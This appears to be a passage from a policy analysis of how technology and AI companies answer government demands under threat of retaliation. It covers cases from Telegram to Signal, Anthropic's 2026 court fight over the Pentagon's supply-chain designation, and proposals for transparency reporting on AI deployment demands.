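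Nacchio made this claim while defending himself against charges of insider trading. Prosecutors accused him of selling shares when he knew Qwest would miss its targets. Expecting lucrative secret contracts would have given him an innocent reason to be optimistic. The judge kept most of the classified evidence out of the trial, and a jury convicted Nacchio in 2007. The claim could still be true, but nobody outside the government has been able to check it.

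Qwest was also in serious financial trouble by then, which would have made any agency hesitate to rely on it. In 2007 it was one of three companies to win places on a major federal network contract, so any punishment was neither complete nor permanent.

Even if Nacchio's account is entirely accurate, it doesn't show that retaliation works. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest kept refusing to give the agency its customers' call records after the 2001 attacks, while AT&T and Verizon's predecessors reportedly cooperated, and that Nacchio's successor ended the talks. Once another company has won a contract, the company that lost it has nothing left to gain by giving in. The effect on rivals may be larger, because they still have contracts to lose. But any retaliation against Qwest was secret at the time, unlike the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in 2026, so it could have frightened only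 companies that heard about it privately.

### Wikipedia and Signal held out

Turkey blocked Wikipedia on 29 April 2017, after the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs it, refused to remove passages linking the Turkish state to jihadist groups in Syria. After the block, the foundation kept the articles up and went to court. In December 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled by ten votes to six that the block violated freedom of expression, and Turkey restored access the following month.

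Readers in Turkey went without the site for more than two and a half years, but the foundation had little else to lose. It had no office in the country to raid and sold no advertising there. Complying would also have been hard, because volunteers write the articles and would have objected to officials writing them. The foundation's transparency reports show that it granted almost no requests to change or remove content in these years, so the block apparently didn't make it more compliant elsewhere either.

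Iran and China blocked Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a nonprofit, in 2021, and Russia blocked it in August 2024. Signal has not weakened its encryption in response. When an American grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. Threatening Signal's staff would not produce more than that without a redesign of the whole product.

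In 2023 Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said Signal would leave Britain rather than scan private messages, as a bill then before Parliament might have required. Ministers later conceded that they wouldn't demand scanning until it was technically feasible. WhatsApp had made a similar threat, and many security experts opposed the bill, so Signal's influence is hard to judge.

But Signal depends on larger companies. It once got around blocks in Egypt and elsewhere by disguising its traffic as visits to Google or Amazon. In 2018 both companies stopped allowing the technique, and Amazon threatened to close Signal's account. Amazon cited its terms of service, and nobody has shown that a government asked it to act. Still, a government that can't pressure a determined company may be able to pressure the company's suppliers, which have less reason to resist.

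### Why some gave way

| Episode | Cost | Before | After | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, France, 2024 | Founder's arrest and charges | 6 requests fulfilled in a quarter | 673 in a quarter | Number of refused requests unknown |
| Telegram, Russia, 2018–2020 | Two-year block | Refused to hand over keys | Block lifted, no known handover | Durov may have promised other help |
| Facebook, Vietnam, 2020 | Slow service for seven weeks | 77 restrictions in half a year | 834, then over 2,200 | 1,553 restrictions in late 2018 |
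| X, Brazil, 2024 | Ban, fines, frozen accounts | Refused to block accounts | Blocked them and paid | No figures for later demands |
| Twitter, India, 2021 | Police visit, threats of prison | Refused part of the orders | 20% compliance in late 2021 | Later rise followed a new owner |
| Google and Apple, Russia, 2021 | Threats to staff | App available | App gone within about a day | One demand each |
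| Qwest, United States, 2001 | Allegedly, lost contracts | Refused | Reportedly still refused | No proof of punishment |
| Wikipedia, Turkey, 2017–2020 | Block of over two and a half years | Refused to remove passages | Still refused, won in court | Little to lose in Turkey |
| Signal, several countries | Blocks | No access to messages | Unchanged | Could not comply without a redesign |

How quickly a company yields seems to depend most on whether the government can arrest or threaten its people. Google and Apple gave in about a day after agents threatened their employees, and Telegram rewrote its policy within a month of Durov's arrest. Executives can treat a fine as a business expense and weigh it against a principle, but few will ask a colleague to risk prison to keep an app available. Laws that require a local office or representative matter because they put someone within the government's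 reach. X closed its Brazilian office to avoid that risk, but Brazil's ban on the platform then forced it to appoint a representative anyway.

Facebook's surrender in Vietnam shows that a government doesn't need hostages if the market is valuable. Amnesty International's *Big Tech's censorship shame in Viet Nam* (2020) reports that Google earned $475 million there in 2018, mostly from YouTube advertising. *Foreign Tech Companies in Vietnam* (Trịnh, 2024) cites an Amnesty estimate that Facebook earned about $1 billion that year. At that rate, the seven-week slowdown can't have cost Facebook more than about $135 million, but a permanent block would have cost it $1 billion a year to protect a few hundred posts. Vietnam was less than 2% of Facebook's business, so a company can apparently give in to keep even a small market if it thinks the government's demand matters less.

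Trịnh found that foreign companies complied with more than 90% of Vietnam's requests about content, yet met very few of its requests for user data. Revenue can't explain this difference, because the same amount was at risk in both cases. The reason may be that the companies, with the possible exception of TikTok, stored sensitive data outside the country. Handing over a critic's identity can also put that person in prison, which is harder to defend to customers elsewhere than hiding a post from Vietnamese readers. Vietnam may also have pressed less hard for the data.

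Access to an independent court helped Wikipedia, but only because it could wait two and a half years for a ruling. X also had access to an independent court but lost, as Twitter did in India. Facebook could not realistically expect a Vietnamese judge to rule against the Communist Party. A lawsuit is therefore most useful to a company that can survive the punishment while the case is pending, and a wait as long as Wikipedia's is hard for a business that depends on advertising.

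These explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to separate them. Wikipedia and Signal were nonprofits with no local staff or revenue, and they would have had to damage their products to comply. Any one of those facts might be enough to explain why they did not yield. Telegram's failure to yield in Russia is somewhat more informative because it is a commercial company with many Russian users, but Durov had already left the country and had personal reasons to distrust its government.

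### Which cases become public

Punishments that reach the newspapers are a selected sample, just as lawsuits are. Suppose governments threaten 100 companies that have refused a demand. Thirty comply at once, and nobody hears about it. The governments punish the other 70, and half of those comply. Retaliation or the threat of it has changed what 65 of the 100 companies do, but even a researcher who collected every punishment would find that only 50% had worked.

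Reporters are unlikely to cover all 70, though. A company that reverses itself makes a better story than one that keeps refusing and pays a small fine every few months. If all 35 reversals become public but only seven of the refusals do, the researcher will find that retaliation worked 83% of the time. Retaliation can therefore look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on whether surrenders or refusals go unreported more often.

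The cases here probably suffer from both errors. Kommersant's 16 countries imposed many restrictions that few people elsewhere remember, which suggests that unsuccessful punishment gets little attention. As for the other error, details of the threat to Google's executive took six months to come out, and they did so partly because anyone with a phone could see that the companies had removed the app. If the agents had demanded a user's emails instead, Google could have supplied them without a public trace.

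Governments also choose which companies to punish. If they pick the most stubborn ones, a less stubborn company might have given in to less pressure. But they may just as well pick companies they expect to give in, such as one with an executive in the capital. A company that sees a rival punished may also stop refusing demands before anyone threatens it. Google's high compliance in Vietnam could be an example, but it began before Facebook's servers slowed, and Google might have complied anyway to protect $475 million a year.

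## How AI companies answered government demands in 2026

The US government tried to control AI models in three ways in 2026. The Pentagon insisted on a contract term, the Commerce Department issued a binding order, and the White House made a request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the contract term in February and obeyed the order under protest in June. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to the request. The government punished Anthropic between the two decisions. Anthropic's later compliance does not show that the punishment made it less willing to resist, because a company can lawfully refuse a contract but not a binding order.

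### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on emails and internal memos. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

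These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the terms. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. This response was the start of the best-known refusal of 2026, but Google and Meta would count it as compliance because it met part of the demand.

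Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

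Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it.

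On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the supply-chain designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business.

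Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes, Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 3252 dates from a 2010 effort to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one there and one in California.

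The two sides were still negotiating when the notice arrived. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here," but the talks failed.

### What the refusal cost

Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. Lin found that eight of them, including the Treasury and the State Department, ordered an end to its use, as did the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

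The largest figures are forecasts. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions. That is a different claim, because the forecast assumed sanctions that Lin suspended on 26 March. The court papers support the forecast better than they support a loss of that size.

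The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company still had its federal contracts. Lin replied that her injunction had preserved the contracts. The full set of measures was in force for only 27 days, from Trump's post to the injunction. The designation under the 2018 law has remained in force since March because the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it.

JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in April that contractors couldn't use Claude in Pentagon work on the covered systems, but could otherwise do business with Anthropic and keep their military contracts.

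### Why the California judge ruled for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment test she applied, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to show that it would have responded the same way even without the speech.

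Lin found the motive in the government's own documents. Hegseth condemned the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. In his four-page memo of 2 March, the main justification for the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public, although Anthropic's terms had contained the same restrictions for two years.

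The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this partly because another government filing claimed that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. She took that claim as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have prevented the designation. This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which said Anthropic could avoid the designation by agreeing.

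She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. In her view, Congress was worried about covert acts such as planting malicious code, which are quite different from a supplier openly insisting on a contract term.

The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. By then Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new version.

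The procedure was also faulty. The law requires the secretary to determine that milder measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that no milder measure would be enough but did not discuss any. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead.

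Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had conceded that no statute authorised that order. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law has a broader definition of supply-chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority held that the definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas wrote that the definition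 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a bad motive isn't necessary.

On the court's reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to decline certain tasks. The court did not consider it decisive that the company cannot access an installed model, because the Pentagon will need new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

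One such case, raised in the California litigation, is weak evidence of a military risk. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation. The judges also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider.

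Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the statute's other verbs, which include "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion by deception. A supplier that openly enforces its terms does not meet that description. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

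Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's record points to a narrower purpose.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

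### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts disagree less about the law than their results suggest, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. They disagree more sharply about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit attributed the government's actions to Anthropic's refusal rather than its support for regulation, while Lin attributed them to Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon rather than the refusal.

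Both sides can cite Michael's memo. It describes the risk as rising when Anthropic insisted on its terms, claimed a role in approving operations and went to the press, and when its leadership questioned a military use of Claude. Only the complaint about the press is clearly about public speech, but the memo returns to that subject several times.

The disagreement matters less for measuring retaliation than it does in court, because a penalty for resisting counts even if it is lawful. Even in ruling for the government, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a demand, so the exclusion counts as such a penalty. The same three judges, including Henderson, had already traced the designation to the company's refusal in their April order, whose text appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain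 Risk" Designation* (2026).

The rulings imply different risks for other suppliers that refuse quietly. Such a supplier may lose only the contract if Lin is right about the motive, but it can also receive a designation if the D.C. Circuit is right.

### The case for letting the buyer set its terms

The government's case is that the Pentagon, like any customer, may buy elsewhere if it can't get the terms it wants. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, adds that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). A further argument is that elected officials, unlike Anthropic's executives, are accountable for how the country fights.

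Two incidents made this concern more concrete. Michael declared that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its bans, a requirement that an officer in the middle of an operation might reasonably object to. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which, according to press reports in the court record, was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this exchange raised concerns that the company might disable its software.

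Anthropic replied that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

The majority in Washington also thought that judges should be slow to second-guess a secretary on such matters. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

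That last argument would apply to every developer of large AI models, because all such models are hard to predict and all developers train theirs to decline some tasks. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Anthropic differed from them in that it had refused the Pentagon's terms and defended the refusal in public. The government's best argument is probably that a supplier with declared objections is more likely to build them into its next model.

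A buyer's freedom to choose what it buys justifies some of the measures much better than others. It clearly justifies ending the Pentagon's own contracts, which Anthropic had offered to help end. It arguably justifies keeping Claude out of products that contractors build for the military, since the Pentagon is the buyer there too. It doesn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude in unrelated business. It also doesn't easily explain why the Treasury and the housing finance regulator dropped Claude within days because of a dispute over weapons and surveillance.

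The government's later conduct also suggests that it did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur. In April the company offered a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei met with senior White House officials in talks the company called productive, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model.

### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order applied to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, so Anthropic's competitors presumably faced the same clause. At the February meeting, he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. He was trying to win an argument, and his remark doesn't show what the other companies signed.

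OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The California ruling describes one feature of the deal, and only as a competitor characterized it. In an internal memo that The Information published, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and accused both of misleading the public.

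A competitor's angry memo is poor evidence about a contract, but how to classify OpenAI's response depends on what the safety layer can block. If it can block lawful uses, OpenAI narrowed the Pentagon's demand without being punished. If it blocks only unlawful uses, OpenAI accepted everything the Pentagon wanted.

The timing doesn't show that OpenAI gave in out of fear. A deal ready to announce that week had probably been under discussion before Trump's post. However, Hegseth had threatened Anthropic three days before that post, and the dispute had been in the news since January. OpenAI may simply have wanted the business.

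Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one supported the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed one of the fifteen in their personal capacities, but no rival AI developer filed in its own name. Rozenshtein, whose theory of surveillance intermediaries appears earlier, filed another of the fifteen.

Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. This is evidence of fear, but only a record of which demands those members later refused or accepted could show whether it changed their behavior.

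### An order and a request in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic protested but complied, and shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Access later returned.

Anthropic therefore did more than the order required. The simplest explanation is that the order excluded people based on citizenship. A company can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from, but it can't tell a French engineer in Chicago from her American colleague. Unless the company checks every customer's citizenship, it can be sure of excluding all foreign nationals only if it excludes everyone.

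A complete shutdown also made the order's effects visible to American customers, who could then complain to their own government. This would help a company that objected to the order, whether or not Anthropic intended it. A compliance table would record full compliance either way and leave out the protest.

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, then released the model widely on 9 July. That was 9 to 38 days after the request, depending on when in June the White House made it. The request may have delayed the release by less than that, since OpenAI might not have been ready to release the model to everyone when the White House asked.

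OpenAI was free to refuse a request, but its agreement doesn't necessarily reveal more about its attitude than Anthropic's obedience to an order does. Both companies knew by then what had happened after Anthropic turned down the Pentagon, and officials who can make their next demand binding can pressure a company without threatening it. OpenAI may also have agreed with the White House that a gradual release was safer, in which case it had nothing to resist.

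### Coding the episodes

The table lists the Pentagon's original demand and Hegseth's ultimatum separately because Anthropic answered them differently. It also includes the instruction to keep supplying Claude during the phase-out.

| Demand | Legal force | Response | Cost to the company | How the public could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, autumn 2025: drop all restrictions on Claude | Proposed contract term | Anthropic dropped most, kept two | None at first | Press reports in early 2026, then court papers |
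| Pentagon, 24 February: accept "all lawful uses" within three days | Proposed contract term, backed by threats | Anthropic refused, then sued | Federal ban, two designations, worried customers | Anthropic's statement, officials' posts, court papers |
| Trump and Hegseth, 27 February: keep supplying Claude for up to six months | Public instruction, backed by a threat | Anthropic had already offered to help with a handover | None recorded separately | Officials' posts |
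| Commerce Department, 12 June: bar foreign nationals from two models | Binding order | Anthropic shut them off for everyone, under protest | Loss of both products until access returned | Customers lost access |
| White House, June: limit GPT-5.6 | Request | OpenAI agreed | Possibly a later wide release | Only if someone disclosed the request |

The table contains one complete refusal if the Pentagon's autumn 2025 demand and the February ultimatum count as separate demands. If they count as a single demand, Anthropic met it in part, and the table contains no complete refusals.

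The last column shows how uneven the evidence is. Anthropic's lawsuit put months of private emails and an internal Pentagon memo on the public record. A customer who noticed that GPT-5.6 was available only to some users could not have known whether the government had requested the limit or OpenAI was just being cautious. If OpenAI had refused the request and released the model on schedule, outsiders would have seen nothing unusual.

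### Whether Anthropic resisted less after the punishment

Anthropic refused the one ultimatum it received before the punishment and obeyed the one binding order it received afterwards, so by the crudest comparison its refusal rate fell from 100% to zero.

But a company that always rejects contract terms it finds unacceptable and always obeys binding orders would produce the same figures if it received the same two demands, without changing its policy. The demand's legal force and the company's history of punishment changed at the same time, so these two answers can't show which change mattered.

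A fairer test is to follow the same demand over time. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and the company refused on 26 February. It kept exchanging draft contract language with Michael until at least 4 March, and may have offered some further concession during that time. But it sued on 9 March, and in October it was still fighting the designation it had received for refusing. There is no sign that Anthropic gave way on the bans.

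This case covers only one company and one demand, and the punishment was weaker than it first appeared because Lin suspended most of it after less than four weeks. Anthropic could therefore keep refusing without bearing the losses it had predicted, much as Wikipedia was able to wait in Turkey. If Lin had denied the injunction, Anthropic might have had to choose between its two bans and billions of dollars in revenue, and nobody knows which it would have chosen.

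In April, Anthropic offered to share Mythos with the government. The company had supplied defense and intelligence agencies since 2024, and it had objected to two uses of its models rather than to working for the government. The offer is at least as consistent with this earlier conduct as with an attempt to make peace.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, the obvious counterpart, is of limited use because in June OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order. OpenAI had also seen the government punish Anthropic, which may have made OpenAI more compliant too.

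A better test would compare answers to the same kind of legal demand before and after February 2026. For example, if the White House had asked Anthropic to delay a model in 2025 and again in late 2026, the company's two answers would be worth comparing. Its answers to routine demands for user data would also be worth comparing, but Anthropic receives so few of those that a change of one or two refusals would mean little.

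The government's choice of tool may be the more important change. Anthropic could refuse a contract term but not a binding order. In the disputes over ICE's critics, officials moved to a stronger tool after companies and users had resisted a weaker one. The Commerce Department's order concerned foreign users rather than weapons or surveillance, so it may not have been a response to Anthropic's refusal in February. But if agencies start issuing orders where they once negotiated, AI companies will appear to resist less even if they are as willing to resist as before.

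## What a public report on AI deployment demands could show

To tell whether AI companies are resisting less or just receiving stronger orders, outsiders would need a regular record of what governments ask the companies to do with their models, what legal force each request has, and how the companies respond. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish one. Their half-yearly reports on government demands cover requests for user data, which are far more common and much easier to count.

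### What AI companies publish now

Both companies divide user-data requests into the same types. Non-content requests cover details such as a name, email address or payment record. Content requests, usually search warrants, cover what the user typed and what the model answered. The table shows how many requests led each company to disclose data, for selected half-years.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | All requests |
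|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2024 | 18 of 29 (62%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | None received | 65% |
| OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2024 | 43 of 57 (75%) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 1 of 1 | 76% |
| OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2025 | 146 of 224 (65%) | 62 of 75 (83%) | 1 of 10 | 68% |
| OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2026 | 620 received | 146 received | 28 received | – |
| Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2024 | 0 of 1 | None received | None received | 0% |
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2025 | None received | None received | None received | – |
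| Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2025 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 2 | None received | 41% |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts only requests received. Its 2026 figures add up to 794, eleven times as many as in late 2024. When a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data became public, Stanford CIS (2025), a law school centre on internet policy, predicted that requests would grow rapidly once investigators learned what OpenAI could provide, as had happened with Google's location records. Google eventually stopped storing Android users' location history, and an AI company could respond similarly by keeping fewer conversations.

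In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed data for a much smaller share of non-content requests than OpenAI did. If the requests were independent, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large only about 1% of the time. But one investigator may have sent Anthropic several requests with the same defect. Anthropic also encourages agencies to go directly to the customer that holds the data, which could lower its disclosure rate if it has more business customers than OpenAI.

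The two companies' account figures aren't comparable either. Anthropic counts the accounts named in the requests it received, which was 55 accounts across 20 non-content requests. OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed, which was 307 for non-content requests in the same half-year. Requests about AI products can be harder to identify at larger companies. Microsoft reports user-data requests for all its services together, so its total doesn't show how many concerned its AI assistant.

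OpenAI also gives police information that nobody has demanded. Between July and September 2026, it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). In one case, OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. A compliance rate rightly leaves out these referrals, since there was no demand to refuse, but anyone who uses it to estimate how much ChatGPT data reaches the police will underestimate the total. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, though it hasn't committed to breaking down referrals by country.

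None of these tables has a line for deployment demands. OpenAI's page for the first half of 2026 covers the month when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6, but doesn't list the request. Anthropic (2026) updated its transparency page on 23 July, about six weeks after the Commerce Department's order made it shut off two models. The page reports 11.4 million banned accounts and 42,000 successful appeals, but not the order. The public learned about both demands elsewhere, so the companies weren't hiding them, but they have no regular place to record them.

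OpenAI's half-yearly tables also don't count demands to restrict content. The policy that the company adopted in January 2026 sets out how governments can submit these demands, and the company promises to weigh their legal basis and their effect on users' human rights.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union require AI companies to publish information, but their AI laws don't require a general account of government demands.

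California's *SB 53* applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, which safety standards they follow and how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also requires what it calls transparency reports. These describe a new model, including its release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and have little in common with Google's or Apple's transparency reports. If a developer restricted a model because the White House had asked, it would have to publish any general restriction but could leave out the request.

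New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A government demand is not a safety incident, and officials could ask a company to delay a model or drop a contract term without triggering either duty.

The EU comes closest to requiring such a report. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* follows Articles 15 and 24 of the Digital Services Act. Article 15 requires online services to count orders from EU member states to act against illegal content or to provide information about users. OpenAI's count would include a French authority's order to remove illegal material from a service the Act covers, but not a French minister's request to postpone a model's release or any demand from the US government.

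American securities law may force more disclosure than any of these AI laws. Forty-two states subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026 for documents about how its chatbot behaves, days after the company filed to sell shares to the public. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) notes that companies must disclose investigations of that size to investors. A demand that threatens billions of dollars in revenue would probably have to be disclosed too. A demand that delays one model by two weeks might not, and a company that quietly accepts a demand at no cost would have little reason to tell investors about it.

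### The 2024 proposal and its successors

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early template. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models on which companies build other products. Every developer would periodically publish a report answering the same 100 questions, on subjects from training data to effects on the economy.

Bommasani and colleagues drew lessons from social media companies' reports, which usefully put information in one place, organised it and sometimes explained its context. But the companies chose what to include, used different formats and often didn't explain how they calculated their figures. The proposal therefore had outsiders set the questions. A developer that declined to answer one would leave the field visible and, where possible, explain why. That rule suits government demands especially well, because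 readers can see from a blank row that a question went unanswered, which they might not notice if the row were missing.

One of the 100 questions in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) concerns "government inquiries", defined broadly enough to include requests for user data, requests to ban content and questions about a developer's business. A company earns the point even if its summary is vague or covers only user data, so OpenAI's short tables would probably qualify without mentioning GPT-5.6. Bommasani and colleagues compared the 100 questions with six government policies, including the EU AI Act as negotiated by early 2024, and found that none required an answer to this one.

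Developers have shown that they can fill in such reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked 19 of them for one and received 14, which on average disclosed new information on about 17 of the questions. The average score then fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the 2025 index rewrote many of the questions and added new companies, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. The new questions cover a developer's largest government contracts and how it coordinates with governments after releasing a model. The answers would help readers see which governments have influence over a company, though not what the company has refused them.

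The Global Network Initiative took up this gap in August 2026. In *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*, Ross (2026) reports on a discussion among its members and outside experts. She notes that current reports don't seem to show whether a government tried to change an AI model's training data or guardrails. Advocacy groups at the discussion wanted companies to name the specific authority behind each demand and explain how they responded. Participants also wanted further guidance for different kinds of technology. Ross doesn't propose a format, so the design below is based on these suggestions and the problems that the 2026 disputes exposed.

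### What each entry should contain

A report on deployment demands should describe each demand separately, because a company may receive only a handful a year. A demand is one government body asking one company for one change to who may use a model, what they may use it for, when they may use it, or what restrictions apply. General laws and a government customer's request for a lower price don't count.

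If an agency repeats a demand with a deadline or a threat, the company should add a stage to the existing entry. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would then count as one demand with two stages. If each stage counted as a new demand, officials could inflate a company's count of refusals by repeating a demand it had already refused.

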